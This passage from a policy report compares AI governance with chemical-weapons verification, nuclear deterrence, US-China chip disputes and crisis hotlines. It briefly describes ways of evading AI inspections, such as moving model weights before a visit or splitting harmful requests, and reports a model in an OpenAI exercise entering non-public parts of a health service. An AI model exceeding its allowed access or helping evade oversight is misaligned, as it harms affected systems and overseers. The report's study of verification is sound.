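| Schedule 1: weapons agents with little or no other use | Sarin, sulphur mustard | Any declared production facility | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2: limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, arsenic trichloride | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
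| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other chemical plants | Most organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Every member country has a national authority, which collects declarations from companies and passes them to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW then chooses a small share of the declared sites to inspect, partly by risk and partly at random.

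### One chemical in the system

Thiodiglycol is both a solvent for inks and dyes and a precursor of sulphur mustard. Suppose a British ink maker mixes 12 tonnes of it into its products in a year. The UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) require a declaration above 1 tonne and allow inspection above 10 tonnes, so the firm must declare its use and may be inspected.

The firm must state which plant handled the chemical, for what purpose, and how much it bought, used, sold and threw away. It must also list imports and exports by country and name its British suppliers and customers. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. Customers who buy the finished ink do not have to declare it if it contains 30% thiodiglycol or less.

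Inspectors tour the plant and then check three years of records against invoices and stock counts. As in nuclear safeguards, the quantities should balance. If the firm began the year with 2 tonnes, bought 14, used 12, lost 0.1 as waste and has 3.9 left, nothing is missing. If production records show that only 9 of the 12 tonnes used went into ink, the inspectors will ask what happened to the other 3. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals and can ask site staff to take samples for analysis.

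Most discrepancies are trivial, such as a wrong address. Inspectors record a serious error as an issue for the firm and its government to correct. If the firm lacks adequate records or keeps inspectors out of a building, the inspectors may report an "uncertainty", which suggests to every other member that the country is not complying. The firm can also be prosecuted in its own country.

The thresholds determine only what must be declared. Half a tonne of thiodiglycol does not require a plant declaration, but it is already a chemical weapon if its owner intends to make mustard gas with it.

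### Business secrets, surprise visits and scientific advice

Chemical companies protect their secrets during inspections through "managed access". They may cover equipment that has nothing to do with the inspection, log off computers, and limit how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. A company may also let inspectors pick a filing cabinet at random, then redact irrelevant secrets itself before handing over the documents. British officials escort the inspection team throughout and check that it has erased its computer drives before it leaves. The UK government advises firms to use managed access sparingly because routine use looks suspicious.

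Routine inspections cover only declared sites, but a member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, on 12 hours' notice. The host cannot refuse. The OPCW's 41-country Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours, according to Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*.

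No country requested a challenge inspection of another in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty state and embarrass the accuser. The power to request an inspection could still deter cheating, but there is no evidence of how well such inspections would work because none took place in that period.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board helps keep the rules current, but it only advises, and member states decide whether to change a schedule. The board sets up temporary groups of specialists, including one on AI that first met formally in April 2025. The *Summary of the First Meeting* (2025) records a warning from Carolyn Browne, the OPCW's director of verification, that new synthesis methods could let people make chemical weapons in amounts below the present thresholds. The OPCW is exploring more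 risk-based inspections, but its members do not agree on how to define risk.

### The record

The convention has 193 members, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it. Eight members declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. On 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all of these stockpiles, according to Nonproliferation eLearning. India's National Authority CWC reports that fourteen members declared 97 production plants, destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use, and that the OPCW carried out 2,053 inspections at destruction sites.

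The possessor states finished destroying their chemical weapons 16 years after the original deadline of 2007, which none of them met. When Libya, Russia and the United States were about to miss the extended deadline of 2012, the treaty's members let them set their own dates. The delay did little harm because old shells in a guarded depot do not become more useful with time. Members of an AI agreement could not allow such long delays if, as in Gan's model, the time available to detect cheating shrinks as compute grows.

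Industry inspections rose from 28 in 1997 to 241 a year by 2014, and Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) reported the 3,000th. By then more than 80 members had plants open to inspection. But Kelle reports that only 122 members had passed all the basic national laws by 2022. Browne said that missing laws had led to significant under-reporting, particularly by countries with sizeable chemical industries.

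### Syria and Novichok

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, the year a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations and gave them up for destruction. Reports of new attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up one team to establish whether the attacks had happened and another to check Syria's declaration.

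Neither team could name a culprit. The UN Security Council created a joint body to do that in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 a majority of the convention's members gave the task to the OPCW itself, over Russian and Syrian opposition. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin or chlorine three times in March 2017. The members suspended Syria's voting rights a year later. Kelle considers the suspension the most the OPCW could do without the Security Council.

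The hidden weapons turned up only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in 2024 and the new government promised to help, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets (Associated Press, 2026). By August they had verified the destruction of 42 bombs, according to *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). The OPCW had rightly refused since 2014 to certify Syria's declaration as complete, but it could not find the weapons while Assad's government was in power.

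The convention's schedules of controlled chemicals did not originally list Novichok agents, a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with one in England, and the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. OPCW members then amended the schedules for the first time, adding some Novichok agents. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a Novichok agent that was not among those added.

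The general purpose criterion still made that poison illegal, even though it was not on the list. The OPCW was ready to send experts, but no visit took place. In October 2021, 45 governments formally put four questions to Russia, which sent a long set of documents in reply but answered none of the questions. Kelle sees such collective responses as evidence that the norm against chemical weapons remains strong. They do show that most governments condemn the attacks, but condemnation did not stop the Syrian government, which had a protector on the Security Council, from continuing its attacks after it joined the convention.

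### Other dual-use agreements

Wasil and colleagues compare the convention with four other agreements on technologies that have both civilian and military uses:

| Agreement | How members check compliance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | International inspections | An opposition group exposed secret Iranian work in 2002 |
| START treaties | Mutual inspections, satellites, data exchange | Russia halted inspections in 2022 |
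| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declarations and international inspections | Syria hid weapons and used them |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports | Members share information; no inspections | Russia has blocked updates to the control lists |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual reports by members; no inspections | The Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme |

Like the chemical convention, the biological convention bans a class of weapons by purpose, but it has no inspectorate, only a support office with three full-time staff. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed more than 50,000 people, and other countries learned its true scale only when scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the convention. American officials argued that violators could still hide work in undeclared laboratories, and they worried that inspections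 could expose companies' secrets.

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and their cases support this, although inspectors did not find the hidden Syrian arsenal until the government fell. The inspections there did give other governments well-founded suspicions, which are useful but are not proof. Defectors or political opponents exposed the Soviet and Iranian programmes. An AI treaty should therefore protect employees who report violations, especially since so few people work on frontier models.

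### Why governments and companies accepted it

Chemical weapons had limited military value. Wind could blow gas back over the troops who released it, and a well-equipped army could put on masks. Most governments lost little by giving up chemical weapons, although the Syrian attacks show that gas was still useful against people without protection.

There was also an old norm against poison. A Hindu legal code more than 2,000 years old forbids its use in war. In the late 1980s, gas attacks in the Iran-Iraq War sped up negotiations on a fuller ban than the Geneva Protocol.

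The chemical industry feared high costs, plant shutdowns and the loss of trade secrets. Negotiators consulted it regularly, and Standfield traces managed access and the convention's annex on confidentiality to the industry's concerns. Companies also wanted to keep their access to regulated markets.

The first of these conditions does not hold for AI as a whole, because armed forces expect AI to be very useful. It may hold for a few uses. A government gains little from malicious software that it cannot control once released, or from a public chatbot that helps terrorists make nerve gas.

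No comparable norm against AI exists, but a treaty could borrow existing norms. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production", so a nerve agent designed by AI is already illegal. The ban also covers the 40,000 candidate toxic chemicals that an AI system proposed, whether or not the convention's schedules list them.

AI companies might negotiate much as chemical companies did, since they too have secrets and access to foreign markets to protect. But they have more at stake, because a frontier AI company's most closely regulated model would probably also be its best seller. The chemical industry lost almost no sales to the ban on nerve agents, which were never an important civilian product.

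### A draft for AI

An AI treaty modeled on the convention could forbid anyone to develop, keep, transfer or use an AI system for making chemical or biological weapons, for disabling another country's hospitals or power grid in peacetime, or for launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. Commercial, scientific and defensive work would remain legal as long as the system's abilities and the scale of its use fitted that work. Rules on manipulating opinion would need a separate definition.

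Tiers of capability would replace the schedules:

| Tier | Systems | Treatment | Chemical counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Systems specialised for a prohibited purpose, such as designing nerve agents | Allowed only in a few declared laboratories that work on defences | Schedule 1 |
| 2 | Commercial models that give testers substantial help towards a prohibited purpose | Annual declaration, protected weights, inspection at 48 hours' notice | Schedule 2 |
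| 3 | Other frontier models in wide commercial use | Annual declaration, occasional inspection | Schedule 3 |
| Unlisted | Data centres able to train or run a tier 2 model at scale | Declaration of capacity, random inspection | Other chemical plants |

Anthropic's Mythos would belong in tier 2, because the skill that helps software companies find and repair flaws also helps an attacker exploit them.

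Rules for listing AI models could follow the guidelines for Schedule 1. A chemical can qualify for that schedule because it has been developed or used as a weapon, or because its structure is closely related to that of a listed chemical (OPCW, 2019). An AI model could likewise qualify because of its test results or because it was derived from a listed model.

A developer would declare where it keeps the weights of each listed model, how much compute it used, what further training it gave the model, which tools it connected, and how the model scored on agreed tests. It would also name its largest customers. A national authority would collect these declarations, so the company would deal mainly with its own government.

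Under managed access, inspectors would work in a locked room at the company and send test questions to the model on the company's machines, without copying the weights. The company could hide customers' data and unrelated research. Inspectors would choose usage records at random, and the company would remove irrelevant secrets before handing the records over. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to similar limits with evaluators they invited, but a treaty would make the visits compulsory.

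### Where the draft breaks down

Thiodiglycol has the same formula and properties whoever owns it, but a model's abilities can change after inspectors leave. A company might test a model in March and correctly place it in tier 3. In April, a customer could connect it to hacking tools or train it further on security reports, after which it might be able to do tier 2 work. Tests also reveal only the abilities that testers manage to draw out.

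Chemists face a milder version of this problem, so they list some families of chemicals instead of single substances. One Schedule 2 entry covers most chemicals in which a phosphorus atom is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atoms. A chemist can tell from a new molecule's structure whether it belongs to the family. Nobody can yet determine a model's abilities from its weights in that way, so a rule that applied to every derivative of a listed model would cover many harmless ones.

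The material balance doesn't transfer well to AI either. Inspectors could compare the chip-hours available at a data centre with the chip-hours its operator accounts for. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. Retraining an existing model for a prohibited purpose might take 1,000 chips for a week, or 168,000 chip-hours, which is about 0.02% of that total. Even if inspectors could account for the site's chip-hours to within 1%, their margin of error would be about fifty times larger than the retraining run.

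A chemical plant offers more physical evidence of its purpose than a data centre does. The UK government tells companies to expect inspectors to visit the medical room and ask about antidotes, air filtration and detectors, because workers who make nerve agents need unusual protection. A data centre needs no special equipment to run a cyberattack. Its records of questions and answers might show what a user was doing, but a user can divide a harmful project into innocent-looking requests.

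A surprise visit would also achieve less for AI than for chemical weapons. Nobody can dismantle a chemical plant in 12 hours, and residues may remain for inspectors to find, but an AI operator could copy a model's weights to another site and delete the original before the inspectors arrived. The rules for challenge inspections would therefore have to require tamper-evident logs that were running before anyone made an accusation.

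The Novichok amendment took 27 months. If compute for frontier training kept doubling every six months, it would grow more than twentyfold in that time. An AI treaty could let its scientific board place a model in a higher tier immediately, and let members overturn the decision later. This would give experts unusual power over valuable companies, so governments might insist on a short time limit.

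The last difficulty is that the forbidden purpose may be a customer's rather than the developer's. A chemical company usually knows what its own plant is for, but an AI developer with a lawful purpose may have millions of customers whose purposes it doesn't know. The convention relies on each member to prosecute private offenders under its own criminal law, and almost a third of members still lack the necessary laws. A developer that serves its model online can investigate suspicious accounts, but it has no accounts to investigate when people run published weights themselves. A purpose-based ban would still make misuse illegal and give other countries grounds to respond, though often only after the harm has occurred.

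AI would be easier to inspect than the chemical industry in one respect, because few companies work at the frontier. The OPCW spreads its inspections across thousands of plants. An AI agency making 241 visits a year could visit each of 20 developers monthly. It could then retest models as companies changed them, provided that only the companies held the weights.

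## Escalation, deterrence and crisis communication

Even with frequent inspections, an agreement deters cheating only if governments expect cheating to bring a response they want to avoid. For the superpowers, the response of last resort was nuclear retaliation. Cold War strategists studied how two countries could threaten each other with it and still avoid war, and recent proposals for deterring reckless AI projects borrow heavily from their work.

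### The escalation ladder and secure retaliation

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, described an escalation ladder of 44 rungs in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. The bottom rungs are diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations, followed by shows of force and mobilisation, then large conventional wars. Open nuclear use begins at rung 21, and on rung 44 both sides fire everything they have.

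On Kahn's escalation ladder, governments could skip rungs or climb back down. He used the ladder to ask what each side might do next, and when both would notice that the conflict had changed in kind. He marked six such thresholds. One separates conventional from nuclear war, and a higher one separates nuclear use on a distant battlefield from attacks on a superpower's own territory.

Simple thresholds are easier to respect. Schelling pointed out that two armies can keep to a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves each guessing how much, where and against whom.

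By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing an all-out attack, a condition called mutual assured destruction. Donald Brennan, who preferred missile defences, popularised the acronym MAD to ridicule it. Mutual assured destruction made limits on weapons much easier to accept, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each attacking missile has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, and a country needs 100 surviving missiles to inflict unbearable damage in return.

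| The defender's 1,000 missiles | Survivors if the attacker has 1,000 | Survivors if the attacker secretly has 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| All in silos | 100 | 55 |
| 800 in silos, 200 on submarines the attacker cannot find | 262 | 217 |

In the top row, 500 hidden missiles leave the defender unable to retaliate effectively, so the defender could not safely sign a cap unless inspectors were almost certain to find such missiles. With submarines, the same cheating changes little, so the defender can tolerate imperfect inspection and the attacker has less reason to cheat.

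Mutual deterrence also required thresholds that both sides could see, and nobody could overlook a nuclear explosion. The victim of an attack had to be able to trace its source, which was usually possible because a missile has a launch point and few countries had missiles. Both governments also had to regard the same outcome as a disaster, which was less certain than it now seems. In 1957 Mao Zedong alarmed Soviet officials by telling communist leaders in Moscow that socialism would triumph even if half of humanity died in a nuclear war.

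### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes the best-known AI version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a state trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger. If it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Either outcome threatens the rivals' survival, so they will disable the project before it is finished, and a government that expects this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this standoff and that it needs no treaty. They prefer it to a voluntary moratorium, which they expect states to break unless it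 is backed by force.

They also describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary because sabotage is much easier than defence. A very large data centre buried deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and spies or hackers might still get in.

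The standoff would need maintenance, as the nuclear one did. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept both superpowers vulnerable to retaliation by limiting their missile defences, and Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding against fortifying data centres. They also propose building the largest data centres far from cities, making each side's escalation ladder known to the other, keeping chips away from extremists, and using inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from those that serve ordinary customers.

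The comparison with mutual assured destruction leaves out a difference in timing. Nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already happened, and a country with missiles on submarines can take time to decide. Sabotage of a rival's AI project has to come before the project succeeds, so a government that waits for better evidence may wait too long.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A government believes with probability b that a rival's project is a real bid for dominance. If the bid succeeds, the government loses 100. Sabotage costs it 20 in retaliation and risk of war. Acting now stops the project 80% of the time, while acting only once the evidence is certain stops it 40% of the time. The expected losses are:

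**act now: 20 + 20b**

**wait for certainty: 80b**

Acting now has a lower expected loss than waiting whenever b is above one third, so the government would attack even a project that it thought was probably harmless. If waiting did not reduce the chance of success, its expected loss would be 40b, and waiting would be better at any level of doubt. The government therefore has an incentive to strike early only because waiting reduces the chance of success.

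RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised the danger of early attack soon after the paper appeared. The main remedy Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer is inspection, which would help. If inspectors provided certainty while sabotage still had a 70% chance of working, the government would attack early only when b was above two thirds. But MAIM would then depend on the same verification tools as a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. It might, but a threatened government could also hide its work.

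### Red lines and observation

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, objected that deterrence needs a clearer red line than the paper provides, drawn well before the point of danger. The paper's strongest candidate is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems design their own successors with little human help. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

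Companies are approaching that line gradually, as AI does more of their research. METR had access to Anthropic's own evidence and still disagreed with the company about whether its July models had crossed an early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence agency without that access would struggle to settle such a question. Nuclear powers also left some red lines vague, but each could recognise a nuclear attack when it happened.

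Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, called this an observability problem. A state that watches chips and electricity could miss a breakthrough in training methods, as many did when they underestimated DeepSeek. It could also mistake a large commercial project for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues are more confident. They consider AI companies easy to spy on. They also suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complied, though they call the idea speculative. In a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence was still the best option.

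Attribution is also weakest at the levels of escalation where sabotage is most likely. Large training runs sometimes fail or disappoint for ordinary reasons, so a company may not know whether anyone attacked it. This uncertainty makes covert sabotage less provocative, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage. But sabotage cannot deter a government that mistakes it for a software fault, and a government may also blame a rival for an accident.

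Bombing a data centre, at the top of the ladder, would mean attacking the home territory of a nuclear power, which Kahn ranked as a more serious escalation than the local use of nuclear weapons. A government might doubt that its rival would take that risk to stop a computer project, particularly one that looked like a commercial service.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, works best if both governments fear the same disaster. Both must believe that superintelligence is near and would threaten the loser's survival. A government that thinks of AI as the next electricity will see sabotage of its data centres as an attack on its economy and respond accordingly. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a plan for preventing escalation.

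### Escalation in an economic contest

So far the United States and China have fought over AI mostly with export licences. Kahn's escalation ladder included economic gestures on rung 2 and a worldwide embargo on rung 20, just below open nuclear use.

Cutting off a supplier or customer is closer to escalation in Kahn's sense than spending more on AI is. A cutoff is meant to hurt, and the country that imposes it can offer to stop. When Microsoft announces a bigger data centre, its competitors may respond with bigger ones, which would intensify the contest. But Microsoft isn't trying to force a concession, and no rival can end the spending by giving in.

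The dispute over chips and rare earths is the best recent case. Rare earths are metals needed for the strong magnets in cars, missiles and some chipmaking equipment. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | China | Requires export licences for seven rare earths and related magnets, two days after new American tariffs |
| 9 April 2025 | United States | Requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls |
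| June–July 2025 | Both | After talks in London, China speeds up rare-earth licences and the United States allows H20 sales again |
| 29 September 2025 | United States | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Announces licensing for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value |
| 10 October 2025 | United States | Threatens an extra 100% tariff |
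| 30 October 2025 | Both | Agree to suspend the September and October measures for a year |
| 8 December 2025 | United States | Says Nvidia may sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers |
| September 2026 | Both | Extend the trade truce to 10 January 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | United States | Tightens chip controls again, including on chips that Chinese firms rent overseas |

Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports the extended truce, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the November controls. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after those controls but reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

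The five weeks from late September to the end of October 2025 most resemble an escalation ladder. Each step was larger than the last, each government could see who had taken it, and both backed down together. Their ability to hurt each other economically probably helped persuade them to back down. The October threat was credible because a magnet shortage had shut a Ford factory in Chicago for a week that May. After backing down, both governments kept the suspended measures on hold for more than a year. This is modest evidence that mutual economic vulnerability can restrain rivals, although it did not stop Washington from tightening other chip controls in November 2026.

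The sequence had no agreed thresholds, however. Washington saw the September rule as closing a loophole, while Beijing saw it as a serious breach of the truce. Many steps also had more than one purpose. The United States first restricted advanced chips to slow China's military AI, and a government cannot bargain with a control it means to keep permanently. Once Washington began relaxing controls as part of trade diplomacy, Beijing could reasonably wonder which of the others were negotiable.

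The escalation ladder also had no top rung that both sides recognised as catastrophe. A complete cut-off of chips and minerals would do enormous damage, but it would unfold over months, and each government might hope to outlast the other.

Economic steps also hurt the country that takes them. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion after the H20 decision. China's restrictions reduced its exporters' sales and gave their customers a reason to find other suppliers. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed the company a minimum price.

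A measure such as an embargo gradually weakens as its target adapts. In a made-up case, an embargo costs its target 10 a month and the country imposing it 2. If the target finds substitutes that reduce its losses by 5% each month, then after about 31 months the embargo costs the country imposing it more than it costs the target. Nuclear threats don't weaken in this way, because a country can't find a substitute for its cities.

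There are some signs that chip controls are losing their leverage over China. Asia Times (2026) reports broad agreement among Chinese commentators that more curbs will push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. After the Shenzhen meeting, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few H200s, even though they were the best Nvidia chips it could legally buy. AsiaOne quotes him attributing this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. However far behind those chips are, withholding the H200 would now put less pressure on Beijing than if Chinese companies were eager to buy it.

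A government that expects its economic leverage to fade may use it early, much as a saboteur may strike early under MAIM. But an embargo directly kills far fewer people than an attack, and leaders can reverse it within weeks. Economic escalation therefore calls for different remedies, such as advance notice of new controls and a clear statement of which are negotiable.

### The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking

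The United States and China have agreed once before on a rule for economic conduct in a digital field. On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, to set up a hotline for disputes about those requests, and to hold regular ministerial talks.

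The understanding banned hacking according to its purpose, as the general purpose criterion does for chemicals. It prohibited stealing secrets to help companies compete, but both governments went on spying on each other's armed forces and officials, and neither would have agreed to stop. An investigator who found Chinese hackers in an American aircraft manufacturer's network therefore had to work out whether they were stealing for China's air force or for a Chinese competitor.

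In a 2016 study, the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found that their known break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But much of that fall came before the agreement. It began in mid-2014, after the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and while Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their freelance hackers under control. FireEye could also count only the break-ins it saw, so some groups may simply have become more careful.

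The understanding therefore probably confirmed a change already under way. American pressure contributed to it, since Washington was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit. By 2018 relations had worsened into a trade war, and a senior official at the National Security Agency said publicly that China was breaking the agreement. That December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign against technology companies. China denied the accusations. The understanding had no inspectors and set no penalty, so the only response to a violation was the kind of pressure that had produced the agreement.

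A similar rule for AI might cover distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Each government could promise not to conduct or knowingly support covert copying of the other country's models for the benefit of its own companies. American developers can sometimes see the suspicious accounts, just as FireEye could see break-ins. But the words "knowingly support" would leave an even larger gap than in 2015, because the suspected copiers are mostly private companies with their own commercial reasons. The rule would have to require each government to restrain its own firms. China would probably also want something in return, since it would be giving up more than the United States.

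### The 2026 dialogue and incident channel

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments should talk about AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The first talks took place in September within the countries' regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), an unusual setting for crisis communication. Lonergan describes Bessent meeting China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, at a bank's offices in New York, where the American side proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

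Later that month, after Xi's visit to Washington, each government published its own account of the leaders' agreements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives almost the same terms but calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and puts the next exchange "in November 2026". According to Berkowitz, the White House also said that the two sides had agreed to use the new name, but the Chinese text does not use it.

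The difference in names is trivial, but it shows that the governments were not working from a single text. The Chinese list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. A separate Chinese statement, which Lonergan quotes, affirms that "AI must be kept under human control".

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command. A week later, neither government had announced a separate date for the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

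Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Press accounts of the summit do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or the opening of the incident channel. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong AI regulation.

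Bessent reported the most concrete result the next day, saying both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This is broader than the countries' 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. A human who approves a list of targets in seconds is involved in some sense, and nobody has said which operations are major. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. In November the two governments made a political statement at the highest level, but they published no procedure for testing models, reporting incidents or checking compliance.

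The U.S. and Chinese governments may not agree on the aim. Since May both have called for a relationship of "strategic stability", which in nuclear strategy usually means that neither side gains by attacking first. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their statements and finds that they meant different things by the term. Washington presented the May summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as the start of a doctrine for the whole relationship.

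### Comparison with the 1963 hotline

Commentators have likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that specified the cable's route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. Operators tested the link every hour. The governments chose text because a leader speaking through an interpreter might be misheard or say something rash.

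The hotline between Washington and Moscow was first put to serious use during the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, American aircraft took off towards the ship, which was in waters where Soviet ships were also operating. Washington sent a message explaining the flights so that Moscow would not have to guess their purpose.

The AI channel has no published equivalent of the 1963 memorandum. EconoTimes points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria for giving notice, a government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

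An AI incident is harder for a government to report than a flight of aircraft. The Pentagon knew where its planes were going in 1967, but the American government may not know what a company's model is doing. During an internal OpenAI exercise in June 2026, a model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have interpreted this as an American intrusion into a government network. The American government could have explained the incident quickly only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and reported it first.

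China also has a record of leaving hotlines unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials have tended to treat such calls as a favour that depends on good relations, but American officials want them most when relations are bad.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to establish in 1987 may therefore be a better model. Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that people often cite them as a precedent. The centers operate around the clock and, unlike the hotline, mostly carry routine notices, such as warnings of missile tests, so their staff are used to exchanging messages before a crisis begins. An AI channel could start the same way, with short reports of models that had escaped their test environment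 or entered a foreign network. Sending a report would not have to count as admitting fault.

Lonergan considers the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, not arms control. The channel could be worth having even if both countries keep racing, and it avoids most of the obstacles that make a cap difficult. It needs no inspectors and doesn't reduce companies' sales. But it has to be in place before an incident. The superpowers had their link running in 1963, only about ten months after the Cuban crisis.

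## Cognitive influence: whether persuasion can be limited like a weapon

An incident channel suits events that a government can date and describe, such as an AI model entering a foreign network. Attempts to change what people think are seldom that easy to date and describe. Cognitive influence includes a spy agency's fake news site, a campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate, a shopping assistant that steers customers towards a sponsor's product, and a swindler's chatbot that pretends to be in love. One model can do all four jobs, and most persuasion is legal and ordinary, so negotiators would first have to identify a kind that rival governments might give up.

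### Cognitive warfare and its critics

Military writers increasingly treat influence as a form of war. NATO is developing a concept of "cognitive warfare" to counter disinformation that undermines trust in the alliance (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation*, 2024). Its definition covers activities that affect people's attitudes and behaviour and are coordinated with other instruments of power. Krewson's *The Strategic Necessity of NATO's Cognitive Warfare Concept* (2025) quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, the head of Allied Command Transformation, calling cognitive warfare "the defining security challenge of our time".

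Chinese military writers use the term "cognitive domain operations". They describe the mind as a field of conflict alongside the physical and information domains, and they hope to weaken an opponent's will before any fighting starts. The idea builds on the "three warfares" of public opinion, psychology and law, which the Chinese military adopted in 2003.

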